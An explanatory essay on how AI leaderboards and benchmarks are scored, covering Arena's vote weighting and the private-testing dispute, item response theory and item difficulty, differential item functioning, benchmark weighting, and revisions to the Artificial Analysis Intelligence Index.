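According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the fit has since July 2025 weighted each vote in inverse proportion to how often the two models meet. If one pair of models has met 1,000 times and another 100 times, each vote on the second pair counts ten times as much. This removes the distortion caused by unequal numbers of meetings in the three-model cycle above. It also makes the scores less certain, because a few heavily weighted votes can have a large influence.

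The fit can also adjust for features of the answers and the conditions of the vote. The style-controlled rankings adjust for length and formatting, so that a model doesn't gain just by writing long answers with many headings. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles, and found two new biases in those votes. Voters favored the model on the left, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier replies in the conversation. Arena added a term to the equation for each bias.

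The resulting scores show only the gaps between models and have no natural zero. Arena has called it "purely cosmetic" to multiply the fitted values by 400 and add 1000 so that they look like chess ratings. To compare scores over time, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* fixed the score of an older open model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1114 and expressed all other scores relative to it.

The software package that calculates the rankings comes with an example that sets no anchor. In that example, shown on LMArena's *Arena-Rank* page, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1124 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 1061. Pro's 1124 can't be compared with Mixtral's 1114 because the two scales have different zeros, so the numbers don't show that Google's leading model of 2025 was barely ahead of Mixtral. A change of anchor would change both Gemini scores but not the 63-point gap between them, which means that Pro should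 win about 59% of their contests.

Arena now also publishes a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval. In the *Arena-Rank* example, Grok 4 is third with a score of 1093 and an interval from 1078 to 1108. Among the ten models listed, its rank could be anywhere from second to eighth.

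### Why a score can fall when the model has not changed

A model's rank falls whenever a better model joins the leaderboard. One reason its score can fall is that Arena anchors the scale by fixing Mixtral's score at 1114. If Arena removed some duplicate votes and Mixtral came out 10 points stronger relative to every other model, Mixtral would stay at 1114 and the others would each drop by 10 points. In July 2025, Arena did strengthen its filter for repeated prompts, which excludes about 10% of all votes.

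Other models can also affect a score by writing earlier answers in a conversation. In the version of the site that launched in May 2025, users could continue after voting, and two new models then received the winning answer as context. About 70% of the votes LMArena analyzed were the first in a conversation. Including later votes lowered every Gemini model's score and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro was much smaller when the previous answer had also come from a Gemini model.

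Retiring a model can also affect its score, because its old votes stay in the calculation but it is never compared with newer models or tested on newer kinds of prompt. In 2023 LMSYS noticed that the March version of GPT-4 was rated 1201 and its June replacement only 1152. The March version had left the site in June, before many newer models arrived, so LMSYS suspected that the comparison might be unfair. It brought the old version back and collected 1,000 new votes. The model still did well, so the missing comparisons with newer models probably did not explain the gap.

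Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, simulated a case in which retiring a model changes how the others rank. They gave four invented models different strengths on two kinds of task. Model B had a 90% chance of beating model D on the first kind, but only a 20% chance on the second. The prompts gradually shifted from the first kind to the second. D could make up for its early losses if it stayed in the pool, but if it was retired halfway, B kept its early wins and avoided the later defeats. With D retired, B and C ranked higher and A ranked lower than when all four models stayed.

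The largest measured effects come from removing all of a model's past votes. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) used about 57,000 Arena votes on 64 models. They searched for the model with the most influence on the ranking and deleted all its battles, 6.2% of the total. Of the remaining models, 28 changed rank, one of them by ten places, and five of the top ten places went to different models.

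That is close to a worst case, since they chose the model for its influence. Most of the order also stayed the same. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, fell by only 0.03. On MT-Bench, a much smaller set of expert comparisons, deleting the most influential model removed 30% of the battles and changed no ranks.

### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* mainly criticizes how Arena treats different companies. Some of its authors work at Cohere, which enters its models on Arena, and they disclose this. The study covers 243 models and about two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025.

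The most serious charge in "The Leaderboard Illusion" concerns private testing. Arena lets developers enter unreleased models under false names and see their scores before deciding what to release. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such entries from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Arena published scores only for models that became public, so a company could test many variants and release the one with the best result.

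Choosing the best of several measurements inflates the score even when the variants are equally good, because the winner was probably lucky. To show this, Cohere secretly entered the same model twice. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper's summary of findings reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but its main text reports a simulated gain of about 50 points from testing 20.

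Arena replied that the simulated gains depended on how much the invented variants differed, which the authors had chosen arbitrarily. By its own analysis, the best of 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and this advantage disappears as new votes come in after release. Arena also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical entries overlapped, and it attributed their 17-point difference to ordinary noise.

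A rough calculation supports Arena's estimate of how much luck can add to the top score. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance alone gives a rating a standard deviation of about 6 points. The highest of 50 such ratings is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, or about 14 points, which is close to Arena's figure. For ten variants to produce a gain of 100 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. Chance could not produce that much spread with thousands of votes, so voters would have to really prefer some variants to others.

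A gain from real differences does not fade with new votes. Arena considers it a benefit, because the test helped the developer find the model users prefer. Singh and colleagues object that a company with many attempts can overtake a company with better models on average but only one attempt. The score then partly reflects the number of attempts, which readers of the leaderboard can't see.

The two sides also disagree about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private entries from academic laboratories between January and March 2025, and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. Arena answered that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But it promised to state explicitly that developers may test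 several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear.

A second charge is that Arena shows some models much more often than others. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. Arena said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly true, this would make the scores of rarely shown models less certain but not lower. If it is not, a model's score also depends on which opponents it meets and how often. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now says that, because of the weights, scores "remain unbiased" however often each model appears. However, the weights can only balance pairs of models that have met, so they can't make up for missing results between other pairs.

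The two sides gave different figures for the share of battles that went to open models, mostly because they counted different things. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9% as the correct one. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights. Singh and colleagues put these at 8.9% and models with downloadable weights at another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

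Companies whose models appear often on Arena also collect more of the prompts its visitors write, and can train on them. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when it made up 70% of the training mix. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Training on Arena data made the model better at what Arena's visitors ask for, with no sign of a broader gain. Arena objected that an AI judge rather than human voters had decided the ArenaHard contests, so the result might not carry over to its own scores.

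Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release, which should remove most of the gain from luck. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every result and to limit each developer to a fixed number of variants, for example three at a time. Under the current policy, developers may still test as many variants as Arena's system can handle and withdraw the ones they don't want, and Arena shares the results of unreleased models only with their developers.

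## Why difficulty depends on who attempts the question

On a benchmark, questions take the place of a model's opponents, and a question's rating depends on the pool it is rated in, just as a model's does. People call a question hard for at least three reasons. Most test-takers may get it wrong (a high failure rate), a statistical model such as Rasch's may assign it a high number (a high fitted difficulty), or human experts may rate it as hard, often before any AI has attempted it.

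A problem labeled hard may be one that some models rarely fail and others fail more often. *PerfArena* (2026) includes results on 99 problems from the programming site LeetCode, which labels its problems Easy, Medium or Hard. GPT-6 Astra passed 99% of the Hard problems and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 94%, so the label no longer indicates a high failure rate for them. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini passed 99% of the Easy problems and 73% of the Hard ones, so the label still indicates which problems it is more likely to fail.

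### Failure rates and fitted difficulties

On the Rasch scale, a model with an ability of −1 is two units below an item with a difficulty of 1 and has an 88% chance of failing it. A model with an ability of 2 is one unit above the same item and has a 27% chance of failing it. The table adds an item with a difficulty of 3.

| Failure rate | Models of ability −1 | Models of ability 2 |
|---|---|---|
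| Item of difficulty 1 | 88% | 27% |
| Item of difficulty 3 | 98% | 73% |

If a tester gives the easier item only to the weak models and the harder item only to the strong ones, the easier item looks harder, because 88% of the weak models fail it while 73% of the strong models fail the harder one. An item's failure rate also depends on the mix of models in the pool. The easier item's failure rate is 82% when there are nine weak models for every strong one, and 33% when there are nine strong models for every weak one.

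IRT corrects for this the same way it linked Ana's and Ben's results, by using items that both groups attempted. With enough shared items, the fit shows that the strong models are three units more able and therefore places the two items at difficulties of 1 and 3.

In simulations for *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), plain averages ranked test-takers almost correctly when everyone attempted every item, and did only slightly worse when results were missing at random. They failed badly when an item's difficulty affected which results were missing. Item response theory (IRT) still recovered the order with 70% of the results missing, as long as each test-taker had attempted at least two items and each item had been attempted by at least three test-takers.

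When every model attempts every item equally often, failure rates need less correction. The Rasch model then gives two items the same difficulty if they have the same number of correct answers, no matter which models gave those answers. Failure rates and fitted difficulties put the items in the same order, and only the spacing differs. IRT models with varying slopes can also account for which models solved an item. *RIDE* (2025) gives the example of two math questions that 35 models each answered with 37.14% accuracy overall, but whose fitted difficulties were 0.599 and 0.778.

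When items have different slopes, which of two items is harder can depend on the test-taker's ability, even within one pool. For example, ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a model with an ECI of 140 but easier for one at 150. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah et al., 2026) fitted item response models to eight safety benchmarks, using results from up to 192 AI models. Slopes varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch assumption of equal slopes on all eight.

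### Items that nobody has solved

Suppose 20 models of ability 2 attempt an item independently and all fail. This would happen about 5% of the time if the item's difficulty were 3.8, 38% of the time if it were 5, and 99% of the time if it were 10. The failures are good evidence that the difficulty is at least about 3.8, but they are no evidence against 10 or 1,000, and the best-fitting difficulty is infinite.

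An item's best-fit difficulty is infinite if no one solves it and minus infinity if everyone does. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed both kinds of item before fitting. Keeping them requires a penalty on extreme values or a prior assumption about which difficulties are likely, and that choice largely determines the difficulties estimated for these items.

An item's difficulty can be above the best model's ability even if models have solved the item. On *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, the strongest model had an ability of about 1.63, and many items had higher difficulties. This means only that the model's expected score on each of those items was below 50%.

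A whole benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate when every model does badly on it. If a model scores 2%, the benchmark's difficulty is 3.9 units above the model's ability if the slope is 1, but only 1.9 units above it if the slope is 2. Estimating the slope requires scores from the steep middle of the curve, and new benchmarks have few of them. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Their 2025 fit put the hardest benchmarks well above every model's ability. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 98% on one of the hardest, FrontierMath Tier 4, but that doesn't show how large the error was, because models also improved.

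An item's estimated difficulty can be unreliable even when many models solve it. Suppose a third of models get an item right, and strong models do hardly better than weak ones. If average ability is 0, a slope of 0.1 implies a difficulty of about 7 and a slope of 0.05 implies about 14, although the two curves look almost the same across the models tested. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one such item can dominate the average difficulty of a whole subject. On MMLU, it found the smallest average slopes in college mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics.

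### How difficulty is spread across 25 benchmarks

An average score also depends on how many easy, medium and hard items a benchmark contains. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, examined this for 25 benchmarks in seven fields, including mathematics, coding and medicine. On most of the benchmarks, they ran 12 models of widely different strength, with up to 32 attempts per item. For those that require a model to act as an agent, for example by fixing software, they used published results from 15 to 66 leading closed models. They then estimated item difficulties with the Rasch model and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1 within each benchmark.

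Sun and colleagues first measured how far the items would have to move, on average, to be evenly spread over that range. On ten benchmarks the distance was at least 10% of the range. It was largest for ScienceQA, at 18%, and was 16% for MATH-500. Scores on such benchmarks mostly reflect whichever levels of difficulty have the most items. They propose an even spread as a neutral default for when nobody has said which difficulties matter, not as the best choice in every case. They prove that it gives the best worst-case guarantee if two models could differ anywhere on the scale. But this neutrality depends on the scale, because stretching one end of it would make an even spread uneven.

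Eight benchmarks had no items in at least a tenth of their difficulty range. AMC23, a set of 40 problems from an American mathematics competition, had a gap covering 22% of the range. On the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder American competition, the five largest gaps together covered about half. If an AI model improved only on questions whose difficulty fell inside a gap, its score would stay the same however often the test was repeated. This is a worst case, and the Rasch model excludes it because in that model any gain in ability raises the chance of success on every item.

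Sun and colleagues then had an AI rewrite existing questions to fill the gaps. Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks shrank the combined size of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. They placed the new questions by giving them to models whose abilities they had already estimated, so whether a question fills a gap depends on those models.

The authors prefer IRT to failure rates because an item's difficulty should depend on the ability of the models that fail it. With a nearly complete table and equal slopes, however, their fit should order the items almost as failure rates would. It mainly changes the spacing between items, on which both of their measures depend. The fit is stable in one sense, since leaving out any one of the 12 models produced difficulties that correlated at 0.97 or more with the originals. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) found even closer agreement,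 0.99, between difficulties fitted to two random halves of a pool of 1,000 open models. But random halves of one pool contain the same kinds of model, so they can't show whether a different kind of test-taker would find the same items hard.

### Differential item functioning

Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when two groups of test-takers have different chances of solving an item even though their ability is the same. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 1 for the first group and 2 for the second. Among test-takers of ability 1, 50% of the first group will solve it and 27% of the second. A single difficulty fitted to both groups together would be wrong for each of them.

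A question that is easy for students can be hard for a model for a trivial reason. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer in 97% of its attempts at a physics question that 87% of students got right, because of the wording of the English translation. The students' results would have been a very poor guide to how GPT-5.2 would do on the question.

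Translation also changes which items are hard for models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared English items with their versions in other languages. On average, 48% of the items in MGSM, a set of school math problems, and 32% in MMLU showed significant differential item functioning (DIF). For those items, the shift in difficulty changed the chance of a right answer by about 38 percentage points.

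The relative difficulty of problems can also differ between generations of models. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,055 programming problems that people had labeled easy, medium or hard, and estimated the ability of 66 models from the easy and medium ones alone. Models released after September 2024 did better on the hard problems than those estimates predicted, solving about 25% of them rather than the predicted 18%. The human labels were important because they didn't depend on the models' results. If *CurveShift* had estimated difficulty from those results, it would have used the models' successes to define the scale for measuring them.

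Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for items that favor some model families, such as Llama or Qwen, over others of equal ability, which is called differential item functioning (DIF). They rescored five benchmarks using only the half of the items with the least DIF. The overall rankings hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.90. But among pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% swapped places on four of the benchmarks. Rescoring on random halves of the same benchmarks reversed only 11% to 25% of those pairs. No family consistently gained from the change.

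*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that comparing people's and models' scores is valid only if the test items work the same way for both, a condition called measurement invariance. Testers can check part of this by matching people and models on ability and comparing their results item by item. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* applies this method to six chatbots on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam. Subject experts then examined the items on which the matched groups differed.

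Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis can find items that are unusually hard for a group compared with the rest of the test, but it can't detect a disadvantage that affects every item equally. If every item were one unit harder for models than for people, the results would look exactly as if the models were one unit less able.

The result also depends on how the tester estimates ability. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), several items on the safety benchmark HarmBench seemed to work differently for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. When the analysis estimated a separate ability for each of three kinds of request, only one or two such items remained, depending on the statistical test. The smaller count may be wrong, because the separate ability estimates can hide real differences between the two companies' models.

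### How far people and models agree

People and models mostly agree about which items are hard when the items range from very easy to very hard. Epoch AI sorted mathematics competition problems by expert difficulty ratings on a ten-point scale. In 2025, the best publicly available models scored above 95% on problems rated 5 or lower. GPT-5 had the highest score on problems rated 6, at 69%, and no model solved any of the three problems rated 9.

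The time people need for a task also partly predicts how difficult it is for models. On tasks from METR, an organization that tests AI models, *BRIDGE* (2026) found that the logarithm of human working time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty, as estimated from models' results. On a broader collection of 1,676 tasks, *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.42 between human time and difficulty for models. METR's tasks range from seconds to hours of work, which makes a strong relationship easier to find.

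Difficulty labels match model performance much less closely between neighboring levels. On the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, people do worse on questions labeled as harder, but *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) found no clear decline for models. In *Putnam-like dataset summary* (2025), models did better on university competition problems at level 4 than at level 3, although levels 5 and 6 were the hardest for them too. A possible reason is that people rate problems as harder when they need long calculations or a lot of knowledge, which cause models less trouble. *RIDE* also used competition ratings and found a correlation of −0.52 between a problem's rated level and the models' average accuracy, where −1 would be perfect agreement. Some of those ratings may have come from an AI, which would make the figure weaker evidence about human judgment.

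Relative difficulty also differs between models. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared the relative difficulty of five kinds of puzzle for people and for GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The average correlation with people was 0.59 for GPT, 0.72 for Claude and 0.62 for Gemini. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.60 to 0.72, so on these puzzles Claude's correlation with people was about as high as its correlations with the other models. On Sudoku alone, the correlation with people was 0.76 for Claude and 0.17 for GPT, though the GPT figure is very uncertain because there were so few puzzles.

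Models do poorly when asked to estimate how hard a question would be for students. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates correlated at 0.34 with the real difficulty for students, lower than the 0.44 of the older GPT-4.1. The models in the study agreed more with each other than with the students' results.

Even when people and models find some of the same items hard, a strong model can solve much of what people can't. On the Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026), the small model Aya Expanse 32B solved 47% of the items that people got right in all three attempts and 18% of the 43 items that people always missed. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of those 43. The researchers examined them by hand and found no single explanation.

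Models and people can differ in which problems they find hard, and this affects ratings that put models on a human scale. The programming contest site Codeforces rates each problem based on how its human contestants perform. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) explains that a contestant with the same rating as a problem has a 50% chance of solving it. Testers can then calculate a model's rating from the problems it solves, but this assumes that the order of difficulty is the same for the model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that performed above 2600 in one Codeforces round and below 1000 in another, where it solved nothing in eight attempts. In the same contest, it sometimes solved very hard problems but got stuck on fairly easy ones, especially if the easy ones called for an improvised idea or experiments with small cases, so its average over 51 rounds is a poor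 guide to which problems it can solve.

### When "hard" needs a named group

The claim "Most models fail this benchmark" is incomplete unless it names the models and the date. A fitted difficulty should be reported with the pool of test-takers and the anchors of the scale, and if nobody in the pool solved the item, its difficulty should be reported as a minimum. An expert's rating should be reported with the group of people the expert had in mind. For AI, such a rating is only a forecast until models have attempted the item.

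A claim that benchmark A is harder than benchmark B needs to specify for whom, because the order can differ between people and models, between model families, and between weak and strong models of one family. The claim is better supported as more groups produce the same order. Some properties of a task don't depend on who attempts it, such as the number of pages it requires someone to read or the number of computing steps in a given solution. But readers still need results from a stated group to learn how often anyone succeeds.

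Published difficulty labels don't always make it obvious whose results they are based on. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) contains six sets of problems in a common format, with a numerical difficulty for each problem. The numbers for competition mathematics, programming and chess puzzles come from people's results. Those for school math problems, science questions and commonsense reasoning come from the results of thousands of language models, mostly from 2024 or earlier. A high number for a science question therefore means that it was hard for those models, not necessarily for people.

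## How the choice of questions changes scores and order

Suppose one model scores 80% in math and 50% in coding, and another scores 60% in math and 75% in coding. If the two subjects count equally, the first model averages 65% and the second 67.5%, so the second leads. If math counts for 70% of the total, the first leads with 71% to the second's 64.5%.

When math has a weight of w and coding has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are

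first model = 80w + 50(1 − w) = 50 + 30w

second model = 60w + 75(1 − w) = 75 − 15w

They are equal when 45w = 25, so the first model leads whenever math counts for more than about 56%.

Neither order is more correct. The models' answers are the same in both cases, so more testing would not show which order is right. A school that wants help with math homework and a company that wants help with software have good reasons to use different weights. The order stays the same under all weights only when one model does at least as well as the other in every subject.

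Equal weights are also a choice, though often an unintended one. If a benchmark counts each of its 100 questions equally, the number of math questions determines how much math counts. If an index averages whole benchmarks, adding another benchmark changes the weights. For example, a second math test with the same results would raise math from half of the total to two-thirds, and the first model would lead by 70% to 65%.

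The order of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 depends on which benchmarks are used. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a general ECI of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Astra scored 170 on the math benchmarks, which was a record.

### Random weights on a real leaderboard

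On the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, the company Hugging Face ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) re-ranked the 4,576 models using 10,000 random sets of benchmark weights, with every combination equally likely. The leader changed in 38% of the trials, and 23 models reached first place at least once.

Many of those combinations are lopsided, and few people would choose them. The leader changed in 12% of trials when Sha and Zhao kept the weights closer to equal, mostly between about 12% and 21% each, and in 63% when they let one or two benchmarks dominate. The 38% therefore depends on which weights seem reasonable, but even mild disagreement about them can change the leader. The leader under equal weights ranked only 441st on MATH, a set of competition problems.

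Dropping one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, from the average moved the leader to fourth place and shifted 1,477 models by more than 100 places. The overall order stayed mostly the same, with a Kendall's tau of 0.946, and nine of the top ten models remained in the top ten. The models ranked almost the same on MMLU-Pro as on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, so the original average counted much the same thing twice.

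Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested a remedy for double counting that compares benchmarks' descriptions and gives less weight to benchmarks that closely resemble others. They collected developers' published scores for 354 model configurations, then added copies of some benchmarks. The copies moved configurations by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking under equal weights and 0.63 under the adjusted weights. When developers report different benchmarks, a model may have only one score from a group of similar benchmarks, and that group then counts for less than intended in the model's overall score. Lin and Lin therefore also tried calculating the weights separately for each model.

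No weighted total can summarize two benchmarks well if they rank models in opposite directions. Sha and Zhao prove that if the correlation between two benchmarks is ρ, no weighted total can correlate with both at more than √((1 + ρ)/2). Equal weights reach this limit. How well an average represents both benchmarks therefore depends on which models are compared. Among 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation between MATH and MuSR, another reasoning test, was −0.64, which puts the limit at 0.42. Among all 4,576 models, the correlation was about +0.5, partly because larger models tend to do better on both, and the limit rises to 0.87.

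### Changing the mix of questions

Benchmarks with similar purposes often contain different mixes of subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks, which an AI labeled by subject and skill. Humanities and social science account for about a quarter of the prompts from Chatbot Arena but more than half of the questions in MMLU. In the Korean counterpart of MMLU, 76% of the questions are about science and technology. A model that scores lower on the Korean benchmark than on the English one may therefore be weaker in science and technology, not in Korean.

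To measure the effect on scores, BenchHub compared 15 open models on 1,000-question tests. It drew the questions in four ways: at random, by subject category, in the proportions of Chatbot Arena, and in those of MixEval, another general benchmark. It repeated this 100 times. On average, a model's accuracy varied across the four mixes by 3.39 percentage points in English and 4.95 in Korean, and the largest difference was 7.25 points.

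They then compared each model's ranks under every pair of mixes. In English, 48 of the 90 comparisons (53.3%) showed a statistically significant difference. With 100 repetitions, even a small shift in rank can be significant, so this figure is better evidence of how common the shifts are than of how large they are. The order changed more visibly between distant subjects. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 31 reversed order between the science questions and those on art and sports.

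Models with almost the same total can also have different strengths. Among pairs of models whose totals were within five points, the median gap was 1.24 points in the total but 4.70 points when each pair's gaps were averaged across subjects. This can matter to a buyer, since a general mix of questions put Qwen3-Next-80B first but a mix designed for a legal chatbot put the smaller Qwen3-30B first. The subject labels are about 87% accurate, so some questions will be in the wrong category.

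Benchmark makers also disagree about what should determine the mix of questions. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticizes benchmarks that select fields by their share of the economy. Kan and colleagues argue that AI's impact is very uneven, and that a benchmark for the strongest models should cover the fields where those models will matter most. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and law. They deliberately left out government and real estate.

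In November 2026, GDPx put GPT-6.2 Astra first, while Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed it behind Claude Fable 5.2. GDPx's choice of fields suits someone deciding where an expensive model is worth its price, but someone who wants to know how AI will affect a typical office would also need results from the fields GDPx omits.

### What a single ability hides

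The ECI has no explicit weights, but its list of benchmarks has a similar effect. Each model is given the single ability value that best fits all its scores. A benchmark influences that value most when its slope is steep and its difficulty is close to the model's ability, because the expected score then changes fastest with ability.

Two models with the same ability have the same expected score on every benchmark, so specialization appears only in the prediction errors. The Claude models, for example, scored higher than predicted on coding and lower than predicted on images. Ho and colleagues found the opposite pattern for Google, with Gemini 2.0 Flash scoring lower than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and Gemini models scoring higher than predicted on GeoBench. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes its models more for code and Google more for tasks such as reading images.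 If the index had more coding benchmarks and fewer with images, the Claude models would probably rise relative to the Gemini models without any change to the models themselves.

A version of the index from late summer 2026 gives each model four abilities instead of one. Leaving aside an adjustment for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, its equation is

score = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − difficulty)

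where the a's are the model's abilities and the w's are positive numbers that determine how much a benchmark depends on each of them. Because the equation adds the abilities, a model can make up for a weak one with a strong one.

The program estimates these numbers from the scores, and the analysts then name each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most. They call the first Fluid Intelligence because it mainly reflects abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. The others are Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning, Agentic Capabilities (for long tasks) and Legacy QA (for older question-answering tests). The fit can show that scores on the puzzles vary together, but calling that pattern "intelligence" is the analysts' interpretation.

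Four abilities predict left-out scores much better than one does, but only 6% of the possible scores exist. The program has to estimate the average test-taker's four abilities from about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of axes.

The analysts therefore added two assumptions. For the groups of people in the data, they required experts to be at least as able as non-experts on every axis. They also assumed that new releases in a model family improve on older ones, unless the scores suggested otherwise. All ten runs then agreed on the axes, but four still placed the groups of people and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis.

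The second assumption matters most on the Legacy QA axis. Nobody has run the benchmarks that best define this axis on models released since mid-2024, so the positions of newer models are based on the expected improvement and can't be used as evidence of that improvement. Anyone who wants one ranking from the four axes also has to decide how much each should count, as with the math and coding scores.

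### The same models on three versions of an index

On September 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first on its Intelligence Index with 66 points. A few days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* listed Astra at 61, eighth of 202 models in its price class. By September 9, the firm had moved from version 4.1.1 of the index to version 4.3, and the two models were tied for first at 53.

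| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |

The models were the same, but several of the tests were new and harder. Astra's score fell the least, so it caught up with Fable 5.1 and moved six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had been level with.

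Version 4.2, which lasted only a few days, dropped the science test GPQA Diamond and added GDP.pdf and AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated office projects. Version 4.3 then replaced a test of banking support with one of business workflows and moved to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. According to Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 59.1% on the new Terminal-Bench, Fable 5.1 scored 52.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.9%. Terminal-Bench has a weight of 10%, so it accounts for 1.9 of the six points between the two OpenAI models, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

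Rescaling a test's scores can act as a less visible weight in the index. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a number between 0 and 1 for averaging by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2000. A 200-point Elo lead is therefore worth 10 points out of 100 on the test and, at a weight of 15%, 1.5 points on the index. Dividing by 1000 instead would double the effect of every Elo point, as long as the converted scores stay between 0 and 1, although the official weight would still be 15%.

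Artificial Analysis (2026) explained why it changed the tests in version 4.2 of its index. Leading models had reached the top of GPQA Diamond, so it no longer distinguished between them, and private questions make it harder for developers to prepare their models for the test. The firm had delayed updates to keep the index stable during major launches, but decided that models were improving too fast to wait. These are good reasons if the index is meant to compare the models available today.

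Version 5 followed in October and put Astra at 57, after the same model had scored 61 and 53 within the previous two months. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported that the gap between the best model and the best open-weights model had widened from 3 points to 12. Tests with private questions or answers now made up 60% of the index, up from 45% in version 4.3. The wider gap might mean that open models had benefited more from public tests or that they are weaker at the new tasks, but the total scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

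Along with version 5, the firm launched a separate Progress Index to track models over time on one continuous scale. Sebastian Raschka, who includes the Intelligence Index in an online gallery of models, stores the date with each set of scores and checks the index version before updating them. A reader comparing two scores also needs to know their dates and index versions.

### A hallucination rate based on different questions

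AA-Omniscience, the factual knowledge test in the index, lets models decline to answer. Artificial Analysis calculates what it calls the hallucination rate from only the questions that a model did not get right. The rate is the share of these questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. Each model's rate therefore comes from a different set of questions.

Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. Model A gets 80 right and guesses wrongly on 12 of the other 20. Model B gets 40 right and guesses wrongly on 24 of the other 60.

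| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 24 |
| Declined | 8 | 36 |
| Hallucination rate | 12 of 20 (60%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 12 of 100 (12%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 12 of 92 (13%) | 24 of 64 (38%) |

Model A has a higher hallucination rate than Model B but gives half as many wrong answers, so users who ask similar questions will get more false answers from Model B.

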